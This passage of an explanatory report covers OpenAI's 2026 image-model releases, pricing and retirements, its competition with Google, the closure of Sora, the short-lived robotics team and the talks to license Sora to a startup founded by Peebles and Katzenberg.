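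At the press event, an OpenAI manager uploaded a complicated PowerPoint file about product strategy, and the system picked out the main data before making an image. Index.vn's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 with Thinking mode enabling real-time web search* attributes this ability to reasoning technology from OpenAI's o-series of language models.

Images 2.5 followed on 8 September. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes better editing over long conversations and a feature, Sketch, that lets people draw a rough outline for ChatGPT to turn into a finished picture. Users could also place comments on an image to show what they wanted to change. Developers got two versions of the model, Flare for speed and Sunburst for more precise editing.

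OpenAI replaced both eight weeks later, on 4 November, with Images 2.6. It added animated GIFs and, for developers, SVG files, which store a drawing as shapes instead of pixels so that it stays sharp at any size. OpenAI said the new version generated images 50% faster than before, and that Flare could make a low-quality image in as little as six seconds. Google's Nano Banana 2, released in February, already took only four to six seconds per image, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

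The table below gives OpenAI's shutdown dates, along with the scores and prices that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026. Quality settings are in brackets, and prices are for 1,000 images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

| Model | Released | Score | Price | API shutdown date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 2022 | 542 | $20 | 12 May 2026 |
| DALL-E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | $40 | 12 May 2026 |
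| GPT Image 1 (high) | April 2025 | 1010 | $167 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT Image 1 Mini (medium) | October 2025 | 915 | $11 | 1 December 2026 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (high) | December 2025 | 1105 | $133 | 1 December 2026 |
| GPT Image 2 (high) | April 2026 | 1171 | $211 | 10 February 2027 |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) | September 2026 | 1195 | $211 | None announced |

GPT Image 2.6 came out too late to be included in this ranking. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Flare* (2026) reports that OpenAI charges $30 per million tokens of image output for both versions, so the cost of a picture depends on its size and how much detail the developer asks for.

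The last column helps in judging how significant DALL-E's retirement was. OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* about the DALL-E shutdown suggested that developers try GPT Image 1.5 or GPT Image 1 Mini. On 2 June, three weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw both models on 1 December. On 10 November, it told developers that it would withdraw GPT Image 2 in February, less than ten months after its launch.

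OpenAI also cut the minimum notice it promised before retiring an image model, from six months in the summer to three by November. It withdrew these models quickly because it was replacing them so often, which is a nuisance for developers, who have to retest their software each time. DALL-E 3 remained available for an unusually long time compared with its successors.

### Competition with Google

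OpenAI and Google took turns at the top of the image rankings for much of this period. In November 2025, Google's Nano Banana Pro led Artificial Analysis' rankings for both making and editing images, according to *Google’s Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, another DeepLearning.AI article. OpenAI released GPT Image 1.5 in December, and it then overtook Nano Banana Pro.

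Google's Nano Banana 2, released in February, ranked first on Arena but second to GPT Image 1.5 for image generation on Artificial Analysis. Both leaderboards are based on people's preferences. OpenAI therefore had one of the two best image models in the same month that the Financial Times described a neglected DALL-E team. The team could still have been short of chips for longer-term research, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI had stopped investing in images.

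OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-image-2* reports that within hours of its launch, GPT Image 2 ranked first on every Image Arena leaderboard, with a 242-point lead in text-to-image generation. On the usual scale, a lead that size means winning about 80% of comparisons with the second-placed model.

Artificial Analysis found a smaller gap in June, when GPT Image 2 led OpenAI's own second-placed GPT Image 1.5 by 74 points and Google's Nano Banana 2 by 84. An 84-point lead corresponds to beating Google's model about 62% of the time. The two leaderboards use different voters and probably different prompts, so the safest conclusion is that OpenAI was ahead by an uncertain margin.

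Other companies were also catching up. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* reports that Microsoft's model ranked third for generating images and scored higher than GPT Image 1.5. By late September, OpenAI had the top three models on Artificial Analysis, followed by one each from SpaceX, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only about 60% of the time, and at the settings compared it cost about three times as much ($211 per 1,000 images, compared with $67). Developers who need many images and can accept slightly lower quality have a good reason to choose Google or Microsoft.

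### How many images people make

OpenAI said in September 2026 that people were making more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its API. In November it put the weekly figure at 4 billion, an increase of up to a third in eight weeks. However, the later figure includes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the earlier one may not.

These numbers come from OpenAI and count images, not people. A single prompt can produce up to eight images, and users often ask for several versions before they are satisfied. OpenAI hasn't said how many people make images or how much of the total comes from ChatGPT rather than developers' software.

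Even so, OpenAI's image models now produce more than 700 times as many pictures a day as the roughly 770,000 daily clips that Sora's reported losses would have paid for. The Sora figure is a rough estimate from the previous winter, but no plausible correction would bring the two numbers close together.

Image generation also seems to have brought people to ChatGPT. According to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*, the March 2025 generator spread rapidly online and reportedly helped attract millions of new users. This effect is hard to separate from ChatGPT's general growth, but OpenAI's executives evidently took it seriously, since Altman reportedly listed image generation among his priorities in the code red memo.

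### The image team in 2026

Very little is public about the people who built these models in 2026. OpenAI hasn't published the team's size or its share of the company's chips, and no news outlet appears to have named anyone who left the team that year.

The March 2025 launch is the best baseline. OpenAI credited 26 people with research on it, the same number as for Sora 2 six months later. Goh still led the research in December 2025. Adele Li is the only new name to emerge in 2026. Index.vn identifies her as head of the ChatGPT Images product team and as the manager who gave the PowerPoint demonstration in April, but she may not have managed the researchers.

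After that, OpenAI stopped listing individual contributors in at least some of its announcements. The post about Images 2.5, for example, lists its author as "OpenAI". It isn't possible to compare the 2026 team with the earlier lists, so many people could have left or joined unnoticed.

The team's output is indirect evidence that it had enough people and chips. GPT Image 1.5 came nearly nine months after GPT-4o's image generator. Images 2.0 followed about four months later, Images 2.5 four and a half months after that, and Images 2.6 only eight weeks later. Some of these updates were modest. On Artificial Analysis, GPT Image 2.5 would beat GPT Image 2 only about 53% of the time. But a team that had lost most of its staff or computing power in the winter would have struggled to release updates this quickly.

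The situation may have improved for the people who complained in February, or they may have wanted to do a different kind of work. The releases don't show which is true, but they make it unlikely that the image group went through anything like what Sora did.

### Why OpenAI kept images and dropped video

OpenAI has never explained in detail why it treated images and video so differently. The most likely reasons are that image generation shared more technology with ChatGPT, cost less per request and was far more popular with its users. Some documented facts support each reason, but it is an inference that these reasons drove the decision.

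In 2025, OpenAI said that its image generator was part of GPT-4o. This meant that better language models would lead to better pictures, and the image researchers could argue that they were improving the company's main product. Sora's researchers had a separate diffusion model and found it harder to make that case. The argument is less certain for 2026 because OpenAI won't say how its newer image models work, but planning and web search in Images 2.0 still depended on abilities that OpenAI was developing for its language models anyway.

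Prices give a good idea of how much more it cost OpenAI to generate a video than an image. Developers paid $14 for a 20-second high-definition clip from Sora 2 Pro, enough to buy about 66 images from GPT Image 2 at its high setting. OpenAI may have made a larger profit on one than on the other, but an image takes much less computing than a video made of hundreds of frames.

OpenAI was therefore able to offer Images 2.5 to all ChatGPT users from the first day, including free users. It had limited the number of free clips people could make in Sora.

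Image generation also suited OpenAI's change of direction in March 2026, when its priority moved from consumers to coding and business software. The company added GPT Image 2 to Codex on the day of the model's release and described it as a tool for professional work that had to be accurate, readable and consistent with a brand. It later promoted Images 2.5 for advertising campaigns, product photos, presentations and software interface design. Businesses constantly need such pictures. They can also use video, as Disney had planned to, but fewer need it every day. It is not publicly known how this marketing affected executives' decisions about chips.

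Popularity was probably the most important of these reasons, because images may well have cost OpenAI more in total than Sora did. At 570 million a day, images would cost more than Sora's reported loss of $1 million a day if the average image cost more than about 0.18 cents. The cheapest OpenAI image model on Artificial Analysis' list sold for 1.1 cents an image, six times as much. Some of that price is profit, and many people probably use faster and cheaper settings in ChatGPT, but an average below 0.18 cents would be very low. OpenAI was evidently willing to spend a lot of computing power on images when they were part of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people already used.

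## Where Sora's researchers and technology went

OpenAI closed Sora but said it would keep the researchers. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), the company said the Sora research team would continue to work on world simulation "to advance robotics that will help people solve real-world, physical tasks". That arrangement lasted less than eight months. The head of Sora left in April, and OpenAI later began talks about letting a startup he had co-founded adapt and sell Sora. By mid-November, OpenAI had broken up the robotics team that grew out of the same research.

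### How a video model could help a robot

Robots are short of training data. Language models learn from the huge amount of text online, but nobody has a comparable set of records showing which motor commands will pick up a cup. Companies have to make their own, often by having a person steer a robot by remote control. According to the newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5*, this is too expensive for a company to rely on alone. OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020 partly for this reason. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, a Chinese-language history of the company's work on robots, adds that equipment breaks and that experience with one mechanical hand may not carry over to another.

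Video is plentiful by comparison, and it shows how cups tip, doors swing and cloth folds. OpenAI told the BBC that the technology behind realistic video could also help train robots, according to City AM's *OpenAI shuts Sora and drops Disney deal in AI reset*. Peebles was more ambitious, describing the ultimate prize as "automating the physical economy" in a remark that Tech Jack Solutions took from Computerworld.

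To be useful for this, a video model has to predict what will happen if the robot does a particular thing. In mathematical terms, it has to estimate

p(o_(t+1) | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_t)

where o_t is what the robot's cameras see at step t, and a_t is the command its motors receive. Researchers call a system that does this a world model. After it predicts one frame, the program adds that frame to the history and predicts the next. a16z, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes this as rolling out a video of the future.

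These predictions let a robot's policy, the program that turns what the robot sees into movements, practice thousands of times inside the world model without breaking anything. The robot can also use them to plan. The world model predicts the results of 100 possible sequences of movements, and the robot carries out the one that ends best. Engineers can also train a smaller policy to reproduce what the video model has learned about how objects move. This is called distillation, and Song reports that the robotics team's internal plans at the start of 2026 relied on it.

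OpenAI had trained robots in simulation before. In 2018 it showed a robot hand, Dactyl, that could turn a block to a chosen position, and a year later the hand could manipulate a Rubik's Cube, though a separate algorithm worked out which moves would solve it. The team trained the hand's policy in a conventional simulator and kept varying the simulated friction and masses so that the policy would also work in the real world. With a learned world model, engineers might not have to build a new simulator for every task.

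### What would have to be true for it to work

To use Sora with robots, OpenAI would have had to adapt it to accept actions and generate video in steps. Sora took a text prompt rather than a stream of motor commands, and the TWIRL newsletter classes Sora 2 as non-interactive video. It also produced each clip all at once, so a robot could not have changed the rest of a clip by changing its actions partway through.

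The physics would also have to be right in ways that viewers don't notice. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026), a blog post from a company that builds world models, argues that a simulation must preserve both how the world looks and how it responds when a robot touches it. Those responses are hard to learn from video, because a camera doesn't record how heavy a box is or how firmly someone is gripping it. A robot could also pick up bad habits from errors in the simulation, such as learning that aiming doesn't matter because missed basketballs jump into the hoop, as they did in video models before Sora 2.

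Small errors also add up. If a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of getting 100 steps in a row right.

Cost was another obstacle, especially for planning. Based on Sacra's estimate for a Sora clip, a robot that compared 100 plans of 10 seconds each before making a single decision would use about 67 hours of chip time, at a cost of $130. A smaller model with blurrier pictures would be much cheaper, but planning with anything like Sora 2 was not feasible. Using the model to train a policy in advance was more realistic, because the robot would not have to wait for the model to generate video before acting.

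These problems are common to the whole field. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), which is optimistic about the approach, lists the choice of training data, model design, scaling and evaluation as the main challenges. OpenAI was therefore moving Sora's researchers to a long-term project that might not work, the kind of project that the Financial Times' sources said had trouble getting chips.

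### Ramesh's robotics team

The move was smaller than it sounded because Sora already belonged to Aditya Ramesh's world simulation team, so its researchers could take on a new goal under the same boss. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* reports that Ramesh's programme absorbed the Sora team after the app closed. OpenAI's promise covered only the researchers, and it is not clear what happened to the product staff, who outnumbered them in the credits for Sora 2.

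OpenAI had been rebuilding its robotics work since 2024. Caitlin Kalinowski, who joined that November to run robotics and consumer hardware, resigned in March 2026 over the company's work with the Pentagon. On 31 May Altman announced that OpenAI Robotics was hiring and said the team had evolved over the previous year from Ramesh's research on world simulation. He wanted robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure in the short term, and eventually wanted everyone to have a personal robot.

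Song counted 19 vacancies at the time of the announcement. By September there were 27, according to *OpenAI Offers Robotics Engineers Base Salaries Up to $500K* (Cross, 2026). The best-paid job was for an engineer to build systems that handle robot training data, which suggests that data was still the main difficulty.

OpenAI has published very little of the research, but its job adverts give some idea of what the team was doing. *Simulation Realism Engineer* describes work to close the gaps between simulation and reality, including in physics and sensors. *Operations Program Manager* mentions facilities where operators and technicians collect data from robots. The team was evidently relying on more than video models. Altman said that OpenAI would build its own humanoid robot and aimed to demonstrate it in 2027.

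### Why OpenAI broke up the team in November

The robotics team lasted 166 days from Altman's announcement to the report that it had been disbanded. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, Fortune, 13 November 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved the robotics researchers into its main research group, under Mark Chen, and the applied robotics and hardware staff into its Applied organisation, under Greg Brockman. OpenAI had reserved a booth at a robotics conference in Austin that week, but Shao found it empty.

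OpenAI confirmed the change and said it was meant to speed up the work on robots. The company told Shao that its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that the best way to make progress was to build on models like Sora, but that its general-purpose models had since proved able to control robots themselves.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to a cheap robot arm with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) called the results after five attempts "astonishingly good".

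A study by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia is stronger evidence because it includes a comparison. They tested Astra, without any extra training for robots, on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot handles objects.

| System | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Astra, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex | 74.8% |
| Astra, generating movements directly | 66.3% |
| Best specialised robot policy on the leaderboard | 51.0% |

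Codex helped Astra by letting it keep track of what it had already tried. Even without Codex, Astra did better than the specialised policy, although OpenAI didn't build Astra for robots. But it still failed one task in four. If failures were independent, it would finish a job of five such tasks just under a quarter of the time.

The result also comes from a simulation. O'Shei (2026) points out in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that a large model in a distant data centre responds with a delay and depends on a network connection, and that neither is acceptable in a factory. He also cites MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake, who noted that companies with robots on factory floors gather data that general datasets can't reproduce. People in the robotics industry told Song that language models are helpful but far from replacing models made for robots.

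The study didn't test OpenAI's original plan either. It compared Astra with existing robot policies, and OpenAI has not published results for a policy distilled from one of its own video models. The company may have compared Astra with such a policy privately, and may have decided that Astra was improving so quickly that a separate approach no longer justified the chips it would use. Shao notes that OpenAI was under pressure to cut costs after a reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in the latest quarter, so its reasons were probably not only technical.

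Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University told Shao that OpenAI probably now sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". This interpretation fits what the company did. The people who worked on Sora had spent years in a group separate from the core research team. Those who stayed until November, presumably including Ramesh, now belong to the organisation that builds the language models. They may have better access to chips there, but they would have to persuade managers of the value of simulating the world with video, and those managers have just decided that robots may not need it.

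If OpenAI's account is right and its researchers still thought at the start of the year that robotics should build on Sora, the video team's work had a purpose that didn't depend on the app or ChatGPT. That makes the March promise to continue the research look sincere. It also makes the team's frustration in February easier to understand, since its members could believe their work was essential while other projects got the chips.

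### Who left after the closure

Bill Peebles announced on Friday 17 April that he was leaving, 24 days after OpenAI said it would close Sora and nine days before the app went offline. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports that Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who had been running the OpenAI for Science project, announced his departure the same day. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reports that other research groups were absorbing Weil's team. The third executive, Srinivas Narayanan, had led applied engineering and said he was leaving to spend time with his family.

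In his farewell post, Peebles thanked Altman, Chen, Ramesh and Jakub Pachocki for letting the team pursue ideas away from "the company's mainline roadmap", according to The Verge. The Financial Times' sources had described almost the opposite. Two of the people he thanked, Chen and Pachocki, were the executives who ranked projects for computing power.

But Peebles also warned in the post that it was tempting to "mode collapse to the most important thing", using a machine learning term for a model that keeps producing the same few outputs. He wrote that "cultivating entropy is the only way for a research lab to thrive long-term", by which he meant keeping a variety of projects going. He credited Altman with understanding this, but the remark was still pointed, since OpenAI had closed his project three weeks earlier to concentrate on its main products.

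He didn't say in the post that he was leaving because of the closure, but the timing makes a connection very likely. In March he had talked about simulating "arbitrary environments at high fidelity", but by September he was starting a company to make video models for filmmakers. He may have been more interested in continuing to work on video than in robots, though a founder also has to choose something investors will fund.

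Gabriel Petersson, another member of the Sora team, left in June. More people have probably left, since most researchers' departures get no press coverage.

Peebles appears to be the first person publicly known to have left Sora in 2026, and he left ten weeks after the Financial Times story. The known departures therefore don't support the impression some February coverage gave that the Sora and DALL-E teams had already lost people. By the time Peebles left, the team had lost both its product and its planned new model, so he had reasons to leave that didn't exist, or weren't yet certain, when the newspaper's sources spoke. The February coverage may still have been right about the mood in the team.

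### The company Peebles founded with Katzenberg

News of Peebles's new company first appeared on 9 September, the date given in 界面's Chinese news brief *Jeffrey Katzenberg与前Sora负责人计划创办AI视频初创公司* (2026). The original report, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*, said that Peebles and Katzenberg planned to train their own video models and try to win over filmmakers. Katzenberg is a veteran Hollywood executive who co-founded DreamWorks Animation. The third founder, former Dropbox chief financial officer Sujay Jaswa, had earlier started the investment firm WndrCo with Katzenberg.

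The founders were talking to investors, including Andreessen Horowitz, about a large funding round. Their plan to train their own models depended on raising enough money, because training a video model from scratch is expensive, as OpenAI had found when it calculated the cost of Sora's successor.

Later that month Katzenberg told Waxman (2026), in *Forget Quibi; Jeffrey Katzenberg Is Launching a Next-Gen AI Animation Studio*, that he planned to start an animation studio that would use AI to make films and television programmes. This somewhat different project could be part of the same venture or a separate one. A company that trained models to sell as tools to studios, and also made its own films, would be competing with its customers.

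In October The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks with the startup about Sora. The fullest account is 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report. Under the proposal, the startup would get access to Sora, adapt it heavily, and sell software or other services based on it. OpenAI would receive shares in the startup. The size of the stake was not public, and neither side had commented. The two companies had not settled whether the startup would get Sora's weights, the numbers the model learned in training.

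Both sides had good reasons to talk. The startup could begin with a working model and spend its money on improving it. OpenAI had finished switching off Sora's API less than three weeks earlier, so the model was no longer earning anything. A stake in the startup would let OpenAI recover some of what it had spent and benefit if AI video became valuable in Hollywood, without building the products itself.

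The talks were still under way, and the company was at an early stage. A later newsletter from The Information, *Utopai Becomes a Unicorn as Video AI Takes Off*, said that Katzenberg and Peebles were teaming up "to launch a new AI film company".

### Why the weights matter

The deal's value would depend largely on the unsettled question about the weights. Customers who use a model through an API send a prompt and get back a clip. The provider chooses the model version, sets the price and decides which requests to refuse. It can also shut the model off, as OpenAI did to every developer who had built on Sora 2.

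An API also makes it hard for customers to improve the model. To adapt Sora to a studio's style, engineers would train it on the studio's footage, repeatedly measuring its errors and adjusting its weights slightly to reduce them. They can't do this if the API gives them only finished clips. A provider can offer to run the training for its customers, but then the provider decides which kinds of changes are possible.

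With the weights, the startup could make much deeper changes. It could add controls, such as one for the camera's path, or train a faster version that needs fewer rounds of noise removal. It could also run the model on its own machines, which would reassure studios that don't want unreleased films on another company's servers. And it could keep operating if OpenAI deprioritized video again.

OpenAI has equally strong reasons to keep the weights. Once another company has a copy, OpenAI can't reliably take it back, and anyone who stole it could remove the protections against deepfakes. The weights might also help a competitor learn how OpenAI builds its models. The Chinese summary suggests that sharing them with this startup would be less surprising than usual, because Peebles already knows how Sora works and how OpenAI trained it. His knowledge reduces the risk of giving away secrets, but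 not the risk of theft or misuse. It also doesn't make the weights less valuable to him, because he would still need the computing power to train such a model again.

As a compromise, OpenAI could keep the weights on its own servers and give the startup unusually deep access. But OpenAI would then have to supply the chips, and a popular tool for filmmakers would need a lot of them. It closed Sora because it wanted those chips for other work. If OpenAI handed over the weights, the startup would have to find its own chips, so OpenAI's shortage of computing power is a reason to hand them over, even though that is riskier.

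The weights are also losing value. Rivals had overtaken Sora 2 by the spring, and the model the startup would get was a year old when the talks became public. Starting from it would be much better than starting from nothing, especially for Peebles, who led the team that built it. But he would still have to pay for the kind of large training run that OpenAI had refused him.
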